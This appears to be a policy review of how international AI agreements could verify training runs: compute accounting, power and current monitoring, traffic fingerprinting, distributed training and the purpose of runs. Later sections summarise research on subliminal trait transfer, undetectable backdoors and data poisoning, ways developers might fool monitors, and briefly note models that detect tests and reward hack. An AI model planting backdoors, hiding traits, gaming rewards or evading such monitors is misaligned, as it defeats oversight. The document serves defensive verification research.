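Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that the declared uses of a developer's chips are real and permitted, and checking that there were no undeclared uses. For known data centers, they propose compute accounting. The owner declares everything its chips did, and the verifier tests those declarations and checks that the computation required for the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done in that time. If the total falls short, some of the work is missing from the record.

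One version of this needs no changes to the chips. It estimates the total computation from power meters and other sensors outside the chips, and re-runs parts of the declared workloads on a cluster that both sides trust.

An owner might invent a workload to account for the shortfall. To detect this, Baker and colleagues combine partial re-execution with further constraints. The re-run parts must give the declared results, the computation that the workload requires must match the chip time reported for it, and its code and data must pass tests for programs written to fool a partial re-run. To hide a week of secret training, the owner would need a different workload that really takes a week and produces the declared results. The obvious way to get one is to run it, which would use up the chip time that the owner wanted to hide.

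The tests of code and data don't exist yet. There is also no reliable way yet to predict how efficiently a given workload should run on a given cluster, which the verifier needs to convert chip time into operations.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues published a draft international agreement that would apply these ideas. It would ban training above 10^24 operations, monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24, and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Its measures for auditing training in monitored facilities include re-running declared workloads. These facilities would also have resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and sensors outside the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the agreement with seven other proposals.

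Such a low limit requires very precise accounting. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. Suppose the owner declares workloads that required 9.1 × 10^24 operations. At 35% of full speed, they would have taken all 30 days. At 40%, they would have taken just over 26 days, leaving time for another 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which is more than the agreement allows for an entire training run. A verifier who is uncertain about the cluster's efficiency by only five percentage points could therefore miss a violation.

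### Recording everything that leaves the cluster

A developer gains little from training a model secretly if the model can't leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. A device on every cable that crosses the cluster's boundary would compute hashes of the traffic. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data.

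Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random. For each one, the developer would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would replay the declared computation and check that it produces the same output. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there is.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust by using passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable and give each side its own copy of the signal. The developer can then confirm that only hashes go to the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the developer hasn't altered them on the way.

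So far the device is only a design. A software simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Its designers expect a small team could build a demonstration device within a few months, largely from existing components.

The device would detect only results that leave through the monitored cables, not secret computation inside the cluster. Somebody also has to guard the building to make sure data has no other way out, such as a hidden radio link. Even then, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak an estimated 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to carry out a terabyte of weights in under three days. Most of this leakage depends on small differences between the original computation and its replay, so making the computation exactly reproducible would greatly reduce it.

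### How much work a power meter can miss

Every operation uses energy, so readings from a power meter outside the chips should put an upper limit on how much computation the chips could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) calculates how tight this limit is and measures, on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the quantities it depends on. The paper assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place.

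The difficulty is that operations don't all use the same amount of energy. On the A100, the figure ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format and to a lesser extent on the data. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The cheapest undeclared operation in the tests used at least 0.51. For each declared operation, the verifier is therefore uncertain about 1.09 picojoules, which is enough for

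1.09 / 0.51 ≈ 2

undeclared ones. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds some more. The other limit is time, since the chip can do undeclared work only when it isn't busy with the declared work.

Taking both limits together, Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter could miss hidden work of up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity over the period. The figure can exceed 1 because they measure capacity in the declared number format, and the chip is faster in some other formats. This worst case may not be achievable, but in a test that deliberately hid work, the meter missed work equal to 0.41 of capacity.

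Additional information makes the limit tighter. Each row after the first adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
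| The chip was in use throughout, never cold | 0.059 |

For the second row, the verifier must also know the clock speed of the prover's chip during the run, which no deployable method can measure from outside. Without it, re-running the declared work barely helps, and the limit stays near 1. The 0.34 also depends on an assumed difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the verifier's hardware and the prover's. The third row is an assumption about what the prover is hiding, and the verifier can't check it with a power meter.

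Even the figure in the last row is too loose for a limit as low as the draft agreement's. If it held for the cluster of 10,000 H100s, the meter could miss about 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month. It might not hold, because all the measurements came from the internal energy counters of single A100s. Power supply losses and cooling would add uncertainty to an external meter's readings. Nobody has worked out how much computation a meter could miss in a whole data center.

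### Recognizing training by its rhythm

A power meter may be better at showing what kind of work took place than how much. In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time, then exchange their results. Power use falls by roughly 30% during each exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that serve a model to users don't share a cycle like this.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) describes a way to find this rhythm in the power supply of a whole facility. The rhythm varies because each step waits for the slowest chip, and overheating chips or congested network links can delay a step. The method therefore divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each piece, and searches for a strong oscillation whose frequency changes only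 gradually. Astronomers use a similar technique to search for gravitational waves.

The method detected at least 96% of training runs by operators who weren't trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The meter can be simple, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

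A 1% false-alarm rate would still mean about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 five-minute periods. For longer monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive periods and raise an alarm only when the combined evidence is strong enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms.

They also tested eight ways of hiding training. The most effective method hid it in 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs that used this method. In a small experiment, the concealment nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

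All the detection rates come from simulated power readings, because companies don't publish measurements from large facilities. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers devised their own model of a facility serving users and have not compared it with real data. If real services use power more regularly than the model assumes, the method will produce more false alarms. Processing large batches of documents, for example, could produce a rhythm similar to that of training. The method also can't distinguish forbidden training from permitted training, so it is most useful at a site that has declared no training.

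### Checking a chip against recordings of permitted work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) examines whether a chip is doing anything other than its declared work. A sensor clamped around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 GPU recorded the current about 200,000 times a second. The recordings cover 23.4 hours in which the GPU idled, served a small language model, trained it or ran unrelated programs.

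A statistical model was fitted to recordings of the current while the GPU was idle, processing prompts or generating text, with no examples of training. It checked new recordings in five-second segments and flagged any that looked unlike the declared work. Three flags in five consecutive segments raised an alarm.

The model marked at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes among normal use. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

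The false-alarm figure comes mostly from idle time, since the GPU was busy for only about 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms while it generated text, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour. The language model also had only 168 million weights. A real data center would have many GPUs serving many models, and the verifier would have to record each model in advance.

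Earlier studies had trained classifiers to recognize AI training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy from a GPU's current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with sensors built into the chips, but both classifiers did far worse against some disguises they had not been trained on. Developers of a monitor trained only on permitted work don't need to anticipate disguises, but its alarms show only that the GPU did something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time during programs unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplications.

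The monitor's weak point is its reference recordings. If they leave out a permitted activity, the resulting false alarms usually make the omission obvious. Without recordings of idle time, for instance, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. But if the recordings are corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known examples of training. Recordings should also span several days, because a monitor using a reference from one short session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

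Such a monitor could help fill the gap in Shavit's scheme. If an owner declared that a chip was running climate models, and a sensor confirmed that the chip's electrical current matched that work, the chip would not need to log weights. Kimpson's experiment makes this plausible for one GPU with a short list of permitted activities.

### Training spread over many small sites

The verifier can install all these instruments only if it knows where the chips are. A developer could avoid them by training at many sites, each too small to require registration. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then merge a compressed summary of its changes with those from other sites.

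*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models what this would cost if no site had more computing power than 16 H100s, the registration limit in the draft agreement. It assumes that the sites have ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second and up to about two years to finish. The last column gives the computation a single well-designed cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

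| Operations | Rule that applies above this level | Hardware cost | Equivalent training in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft agreement | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | Safety duties in the EU's AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | Transparency duties in California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The objection is therefore serious for low limits, since many companies and some criminal groups could afford $1.6 million. It is much weaker at 10^26 operations, because a developer would spend billions of dollars to get a model that one cluster could match with about a fifth of the computation. The estimates for 10^26 operations are also the least certain. The largest run of this kind so far, Covenant-72B, used about 200 times fewer operations (4.8 × 10^23), and the estimates of lost efficiency come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

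Spreading out the chips defeats a verifier who looks for large buildings or monitors only large clusters, but it doesn't defeat Shavit's sampling, because the chance of picking a chip from the forbidden run depends on how many chips took part, not on where they were. Sampling works only if the chips are on the verifier's list, and low limits require many inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If each is as fast as an H100, Shavit's formula gives about 154,000 inspections a year for a limit of 10^25 operations and 1.5 million for a limit of 10^24. At 1,000 inspections per person a year, the lower limit would require about 1,500 inspectors.

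Rahman also starts with a register of individual chips. Distributed training is inefficient, so it needs more chips, and gathering enough of them unnoticed is harder. Future chips could also confirm their location by exchanging signals with servers at known places, since the signal delay limits how far a chip can be from each server. If thousands of chips stopped responding, that alone would be a warning. But current chips lack this feature, and many can't be upgraded.

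Rahman also recommends requiring clusters to register if they have more memory than 16 H100s, even if their processing power is below the limit. A site's memory determines how large a model it can train. Rahman estimates that this rule would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 operations by about 50% and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

More sites need more staff, any of whom might report the operation. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Inspectors could follow up on reports with short-notice inspections. The United States and Russia each allowed 18 such inspections of their nuclear facilities a year between 2011 and 2022.

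These measures are much more convincing against companies than against governments. Rahman rates informant programs as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, and rates no other recommended measure above medium against states. Rahman rejects monitoring internet traffic because an encrypted stream of less than 40 megabits per second doesn't stand out.

### What total accounting would require

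To account for all AI computation, a verifier would have to track every new chip, find every existing one and check what all of them are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how difficult each task becomes as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

Tracking new chips is the easiest part because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a registered data center. This gets harder only gradually as the limit falls, because a secret chip factory would be larger and easier to find than a secret cluster.

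Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has located far fewer chips than it has traced to owners. The facilities it has identified contain only about 15% of the total, but it looked only for the largest facilities, and a government could demand the locations of the rest.

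Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden facilities to be the first task to fail. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One automated classifier recognized every data center above that size in its test images and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. These detection limits apply to owners who aren't trying to hide their sites, but intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

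A site barely large enough to detect in satellite images could still do a lot of computation. Running at 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days and reach 10^26 in less than ten months. Satellite images could therefore help enforce a limit near 10^26 much better than one of 10^24, and enforcing a low limit would depend on chip registers and informants.

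Inspections and camera monitoring of chips at known sites could start immediately, but the technical instruments are not ready. Baker and colleagues list external sensors, network taps and tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop or build. Rahman recommends informant programs, which have a partial precedent in a bill the US Senate passed in 2026. It would reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips, but it does not cover unauthorized training. Under the draft agreement, if inspectors can't establish what a chip is doing, its owner must switch it off, and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

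## What a verified record says about the purpose of a training run

Suppose a verifier has established that the transcript is genuine and complete and that the developer has no undeclared runs. The developer has also declared the run's purpose, and the verifier wants to know how much of that declaration the record can confirm.

Take a company that downloads an openly published language model with 7 billion weights and trains it further on 2 billion tokens of computer code. It declares that the result is a programming assistant for its own staff. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took

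6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^9) = 8.4 × 10^19 operations

This is a small run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft agreement discussed above, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) leave training unmonitored below 10^22 operations, about 120 times this run's total. At the speed they assume, 16 H100s would finish this run in an hour and a half.

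### Inputs, results and intentions

What the record can confirm depends on the kind of rule the company has to obey.

| What the rule restricts | Examples | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A limit on computation, banned data, a required safety dataset, a list of approved methods | The committed record |
| Results | A maximum score on a benchmark | The record and tests of the finished model |
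| Intention or later use | No research into better training methods, no military use | Facts outside the record |

The verifier can use the record to check whether a run followed rules about inputs. It can count the operations, search the 2 billion tokens for banned files and compare the training code with a list of approved methods. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would check the code of every run above 10^22 operations against such a list.

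Whether a run breaks such a rule can still depend on the rule's wording. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an agreement might cap code at 5% of a model's training data. The company's run consists entirely of code, so it seems to break this rule. But if the rule counts everything the model has ever been trained on, and the original model was trained on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the new code is only 0.1% of the total.

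If a rule requires a company to train on a safety dataset, the verifier can confirm that it did, but the effect may not last. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues note in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) that safety training suppresses unwanted behavior without removing the capability behind it, and that later fine-tuning has repeatedly brought the behavior back at very little cost. The rule therefore has to cover the model's later training too.

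Checking compliance with rules about results requires testing the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes attestable audits, which run the tests inside trusted hardware so that outsiders can confirm which tests were run on which model and that nobody altered the scores.

A high score proves the model has a capability, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks one. The model might do better with other prompts or a little more training, and some models detect when they are being tested. Scher's example rule also sets a maximum score on benchmarks of AI research, and Scher expects evaluators to fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Even so, nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

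A verified record can't establish the intentions behind a training run. Allen and colleagues describe automated decisions as a chain from a person's intent to a program and from the program to its output. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can certify that the output came from the program, but they don't cover the step from intent to program.

### Asking questions about hidden data

A verifier can test many rules about inputs and results without seeing the data or the weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for this, ZkAudit, which has a training stage and an audit stage.

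In the training stage, the developer commits to every item in the dataset and publishes the commitments in sorted order. A public source of random numbers then determines the order in which the model trains on the items, so the developer can't choose an order that biases the model. The developer proves each update in zero knowledge and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

In the audit stage, someone asks a question about the data and the model, written as a function F. The developer computes

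answer = F(data, weights)

and publishes the answer with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. The auditor learns the answer but nothing else about the data or weights, though the system does reveal the model's architecture.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried several audits on small models.

| Question | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Is any training image too similar to a copyright holder's image? | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
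| Which demographic groups appear in the data? | The same pictures | $108 |
| Does the system rank an item lower than it should? | A film recommender | $0.42 for a rough answer, $10.59 for a more precise one |
| How would the model behave if its inputs or settings had been different? | A film recommender | $8,456 |

The last audit costs the most because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs.

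For the programming assistant, F could return the share of tokens that are code, or check whether any file resembles a known attack program. The copyright audit cost about 10 cents per image. At that price, checking 2 million code files would cost about $200,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because comparing programs takes a larger network than comparing pictures of flowers. The company would also have to prove the training itself, and for a model of this size, the proof takes hundreds of times as much computation as the training run.

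A developer can't tailor its data to an auditor's question if it commits to the data before learning the question. But laws and treaties are public, so the developer will often know the question in advance. If F relies on a classifier that flags dangerous text, the developer can reword forbidden documents until the classifier passes them, and only then commit to the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not protect against manipulated data.

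The formula also implies a limit on any such audit. Two companies with different purposes can have identical transcripts, in which case F gives the same answer for both, whatever the question, and better cryptography can't change that.

### One transcript, two purposes

If everything works as intended, the methods described in earlier sections would confirm the following about the company's run.

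| Method | What it would confirm |
|---|---|
| Early commitment | The code files and the original model existed by a certain date and have not changed since |
| Re-execution of random segments | Nearly all the logged updates follow from the listed data and settings |
| Memorization tests | The company did not skip a large share of the listed data |
| Signed records | The company's software made the record during training, not afterwards |
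| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights follow from the committed data |
| Attestation | A chip signed a statement that a known program turned this data into these weights |
| Compute accounting | The company's known chips did no other large job at the time |

All of this would also be true if the run had been an experiment in forbidden research. The draft agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, but permits work on specific applications. Under this rule, a programming assistant for the company's staff is probably allowed, but a trial of a powerful new training method is not.

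Suppose the company has invented a better way to choose training data. It tests the method by picking 2 billion tokens from a much larger collection of code, fine-tuning the model on them, and comparing the result with a model trained on randomly picked code. The transcript lists the chosen files but not how the company chose them.

Or suppose the invention is a new optimizer. To test it, the company needs one run with the new optimizer and a comparison run with the usual one. The comparison run uses only approved methods, and its transcript could match that of an honest programming assistant bit for bit.

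The run's small size does not rule out forbidden research. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations, and the company's run used less than a tenth of that. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a forbidden research program would eventually need bigger runs, which are easier to find.

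A run can also serve two purposes. After the experiment, the company could give the comparison model to its programmers, who might find it useful. The company's declaration would then be true but incomplete, and the verifier could watch the programmers use the assistant without learning anything about the experiment.

### Evidence from before and after the run

Arms inspectors once faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. They looked identical from the outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts developed equipment to tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. This worked because the missiles differed physically. If two training runs with different purposes produce identical transcripts, the verifier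 has to examine what the company did before and after the run.

| Evidence | Typical of an assistant | Typical of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the company's code | Work on the tool that programmers will use | A new optimizer or a new way of choosing data |
| Companion runs | A few runs that vary ordinary settings | Matched runs that differ only in the new method |
| Evaluations | Tasks from the company's own projects | Loss for a given amount of computation, measured at several model sizes |
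| Use of the result | Staff use the model for months | Nobody runs the model once the measurements are done |

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research, and several would produce evidence of this kind. Companies could register their research plans in advance and keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs. They could enter every software change in a signed ledger, which would make it harder to invent a history later. An AI system could read all the code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors could also interview staff or work inside the company full-time.

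Registration is useful even if companies can lie, because a company can't easily claim that it misunderstood the rules if inspectors find matched runs that appear in no registered plan. Plans are hard to judge, though, because reviewers have to assess them before anyone knows what the research will lead to.

Each piece of evidence is weak by itself, because companies also train sets of nearly identical models to find good settings for a product, and a careful product team will measure the loss. Suppose one in 50 runs like this is a forbidden experiment, and matched companion runs are three times as common among experiments as among products. Finding such runs raises the odds that the run is an experiment from 1:49 to 3:49, a probability of about 6%. Four such signs together, if independent and equally strong, would raise the odds to 81:49, or about 62%.

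In practice the signs would not be independent, and a company that knew what inspectors were looking for would leave fewer of them. Such evidence can justify an interview or an inspection, but it will seldom prove a violation unless a participant talks or inspectors find the new method itself.

### Harmless-looking data

Recent experiments cast doubt on the example's assumption that the verifier can tell from the data what kind of model the run will produce. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pass on a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

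*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. Asked for its favorite animal, the student named owls 48 percentage points more often than before. Traits also passed through computer code and mathematical reasoning. When the teacher behaved badly in many ways, the student picked up some of that behavior from numbers alone.

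Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. They told each teacher to love a certain animal and had it rephrase sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any version that changed the meaning. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 points compared with students of a neutral teacher, and by 18 points even when all the sentences were insults to dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the experiment used only one model, GPT-4.1 nano.

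This matters for the programming assistant if another model wrote some of the 2 billion tokens. A verifier could read every line, find only useful code, and still miss a trait passed on by the model that wrote it. Testing for one suspected trait may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on a teacher's data can strengthen a similar trait in the student more than it strengthens the teacher's own trait.

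It is unclear how often this happens outside such experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation. It was strongest when the small added matrices were medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new fine-tuning tasks, but those experiments also used low-rank adaptation.

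Nief and colleagues could examine only models with public weights. The original study found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. Their explanation may therefore be right for the models they tested but may not explain the original study's strongest results.

The effect also depended on the instructions the model received at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training. Without instructions, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the original model's 9%. A transcript would show whether the company trained small matrices or all the weights, but not what instructions the company will give the assistant later, so an evaluator who used different instructions could miss the trait.

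Finding the responsible data afterwards is difficult. Weckbecker and colleagues tried three methods that estimate how much each part of the training data contributed to a behavior. The best could usually identify individual tokens that caused much of the effect. But when the researchers used the scores to remove whole examples, the results varied widely between models and animals, and in one model almost nothing worked. A stronger method compares the data with what other teachers would have written, but a verifier will rarely have access to those teachers.

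*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without making the model worse at its task. Gisler and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly. A training transcript should therefore state each file's origin as well as its contents.

### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

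Even a run with harmless data and correct updates can produce a model with a secret flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

One of their constructions uses a learning method that draws a large set of random numbers and then fits a simple model on top of them. The company uses exactly the data and algorithm that the bank asked for and cheats only in drawing the numbers, which look random but contain a pattern that works as a secret key. With the key, the company can change the decision on almost any application by slightly altering the application.

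Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honest one, even if the tester has the whole network, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which some modern cryptography relies on, are hard. They proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, but not for the deep networks used as language models.

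A transcript of the bank's model would pass re-execution and every other test of the updates, because all the updates are correct. The remedy is to take the choice of random numbers away from the developer. Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to do this:

- The verifier supplies the numbers.
- The developer proves that it drew them properly.
- Several servers generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

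Computing the seed from the training data, as Choi and colleagues proposed, should have much the same effect.

Certified random numbers solve the problem only when the client decides everything else. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the problem is much harder when the company also supplies the expertise and chooses the data and method. A developer under investigation will have made these choices itself.

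They are also of limited use for the programming assistant. Its training starts from published weights, so random numbers affect little more than the order of its training data. If the original model contains a backdoor, a perfect record of the fine-tuning won't reveal it. Fine-tuning might not remove it either, since Goldwasser and colleagues describe another kind of backdoor, based on digital signatures, that can survive further training. The verifier would need a record of how the original model was trained.

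*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors planted through the data can't have the same protection if the secret enters training only through the labels, meaning the responses the attacker attaches to the examples. For the backdoor to work, training has to teach the model a rule for which inputs trigger it. Anyone who has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way.

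Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker could plant the secret rule and the defender could recover it when the rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

Certified random numbers and re-execution would thus push an attacker toward a method that can't hide its trigger perfectly. In practice, though, the defender needs examples known to set off the backdoor. The company's transcript would contain the poisoned examples, but the verifier would have to recognize them among 2 billion tokens. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the text of the examples around a secret key.

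### What a reward reveals

Suppose the company next improves its assistant with reinforcement learning. The transcript then includes the tasks, the software environment where the model attempts them, and the program that scores each attempt. This should be better evidence of the company's aim than the code files were, because a large collection of code is useful for almost anything and the scores determine which behavior the training strengthens.

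The declared purpose looks plausible if the model earns its reward by passing the tests for the company's own software. If the reward is instead for rewriting training programs so that a small model learns faster, the company is evidently interested in AI research. A verifier could hardly have distinguished these two projects using only the text data.

Inferring a training run's purpose from its record requires caution because skills carry over from one task to another. A model that learned to repair the company's software can probably repair training programs too. Many tasks, such as finding security holes, also have more than one use.

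The scoring program is often a neural network, so the verifier can see the scores but not the standards behind them, which are encoded in billions of weights that nobody can read. Even a simple scoring program may reward something the developer didn't want, because models often find unintended ways to earn a high score. Scher and colleagues mention this behavior as a persistent problem in current models. Records of reinforcement learning are also harder to verify.

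There seems to be no published experiment on how well inspectors can infer a developer's aims from its rewards. Researchers could easily design one. They could give reviewers the tasks and scoring programs from projects with known aims, including some from developers who had tried to disguise theirs, and count how often the reviewers identified the aims correctly. Until someone does this, a specific reward written as ordinary code deserves some weight as evidence of the developer's aims, while a general one scored by another model is probably little better than text.

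### Can rules do without purpose?

One response is that rules should not depend on purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that regulations would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but that people understand the dangers too poorly for this to work. It therefore proposes the simpler task of verifying that nobody is using chips for large training runs.

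Scher and colleagues add that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and neither side had to establish why the other was testing. The draft agreement goes further by making purpose a legal presumption. Unauthorized development that breaks its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so an inspector who finds such a run doesn't need to know what its developer intended.

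This argument is strong between rival states, because each would interpret any ambiguous evidence in its own favor. It also applies between governments and developers, because a government that can punish developers for suspected intentions can easily abuse that power.

Baker and colleagues stress that proving a model used less than a certain amount of computation doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger. Determining whether it does requires a separate analysis.

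A limit on computation can allow too much. The company's run falls far below the level at which monitoring begins, even if it is part of a forbidden research program. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 8.4 × 10^19 operations could match one of 10^22 after

log(120) / log(3) ≈ 4.4 years

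The draft agreement bans research into better training methods partly to prevent this. But whether such a ban covers a piece of research depends on what the research is meant to achieve, or is likely to, so inspectors would still have to consider its purpose.

The same limit can also forbid too much. The ban above 10^24 operations would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24. It would also apply to a large model for designing medicines, so the draft lets its technical body make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Someone then has to decide whether a developer who asks for a medical exception plans to build a medical model.

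Rules are hard to write without referring to purpose, but they can often replace it with conditions that a verifier can measure. A medical exception could require that nearly all the training data be medical, that the model do poorly on general tasks even after evaluators try to improve it, and that it run only on registered machines. A dishonest developer could still apply for the exception, but would have to give up much of what made the forbidden model attractive.

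The company could accept similar conditions for its programming assistant by using an approved method to choose the data, declaring every related run and agreeing not to train a matched model for comparison. It might still learn something about training methods from a single run, but much less than from a proper experiment.
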